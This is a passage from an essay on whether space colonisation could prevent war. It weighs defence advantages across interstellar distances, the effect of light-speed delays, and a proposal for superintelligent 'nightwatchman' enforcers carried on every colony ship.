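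The astronomer Milan Ćirković's reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. Invaders seeking plunder would have little to gain, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever they came for and billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to spread a religion could do it far more easily by radio. Ćirković also calculates that a weapon capable of destroying the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

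Economic growth would make a long-distance attack even less promising. Suppose that a colony 20 light years away doubles its wealth every ten years. Its enemy sees it as it was 20 years ago, and a fleet travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes another 80 years to arrive. By then the colony is about a thousand times richer than it looked when the enemy planned the attack.

A target that can move would also be hard to hit. If it is 10 light years away, the attacker has to aim using light that left it 10 years earlier, and a laser beam takes another 10 years to arrive. A space habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second, less than walking pace, at the start of those 20 years would end up about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, farther than the Moon is from the Earth. A guided missile could correct its aim, but it would give the defenders some warning.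 At 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive 1.1 years after they saw the launch.

However, planets cannot dodge attacks, and delays within the solar system last only minutes or hours. The replies to Torres are therefore much stronger for interstellar wars than for the wars around Earth that worry Deudney.

Ćirković also expects minds that are no longer biological to lose the aggression that humans evolved. This argument is less persuasive, because Fearon's commitment problem does not depend on aggression.

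A strong defence would also have drawbacks. Robert Wiblin argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in wars between galaxies, so mature civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first. That would make war less attractive but give everyone a reason to settle galaxies quickly, as in Hanson's model. Strong defences would also protect bad rulers. If Pol Pot had governed a well-defended star system, an invasion like Vietnam's could not have removed him from power.

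### The same rules on every ship

Forethought's article proposes to get around the delays by requiring every ship leaving the solar system to carry its own enforcer, a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would block a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on a vast scale or trying to destroy the universe, and otherwise leave the colony to govern itself. It would not let any new ship leave without a copy of itself. If colonies in different systems made a contract, their nightwatchmen could enforce it at both ends.

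Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a powerful enough experiment might create a bubble that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached, so distance would protect nobody. Ćirković dismisses this as pure speculation. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25 per cent that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it deliberately. If this is possible, the nightwatchman would have to prevent any attempt, because punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless.

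It would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If people settled 100 billion star systems and each nightwatchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, the chance that at least one would fail would still be about 10 per cent. If they all had the same design, one hidden flaw could make them all fail. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one design is bad. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only their narrow rules.

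This scheme is a version of the constrained expansion that Hanson calls "crazy hard". It could still count as a singleton, because Bostrom allows for singletons based on shared values, but nobody would be in day-to-day command. Forethought suggests that everyone could vote on a new prohibition and the nightwatchmen would then adopt it, but a vote across the galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. If two distant regions meanwhile adopted conflicting rules, their nightwatchmen might each treat the other as the lawbreaker. Never changing the rules would be the safest way to keep them united, but it would lock in the judgement of whoever wrote them.

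### War at the edge of its reach

A singleton with enforcers on every ship could prevent war wherever those ships went, but not in places that independent settlers had reached first. Suppose a ship leaves at half the speed of light and, ten years later, a new world government sends a nightwatchman after it at 60 per cent of the speed of light. The nightwatchman needs 50 years to catch up, by which time both are 30 light years from Earth. If the settlers stop before then, they have years to prepare. If they are travelling at nearly the speed of light, the nightwatchman may not catch them until they stop.

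The same limit applies to aliens, if there are any. Two civilisations that had each abolished war at home would meet as two armed powers with no common ruler, and each one's rules might require it to bring the other under control.

A singleton would therefore prevent war only within its reach, and wars could still break out at its borders. If it formed before the first independent ship left, it might have no human rivals, and only aliens could bring war back. If it formed later, its border with rivals could lie between neighbouring stars, where distance would probably make wars rare, though not impossible.

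In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will carry most galaxies so far apart that no ship or signal can travel between them. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. War between those galaxies would be physically impossible, whether or not a singleton had ever existed.
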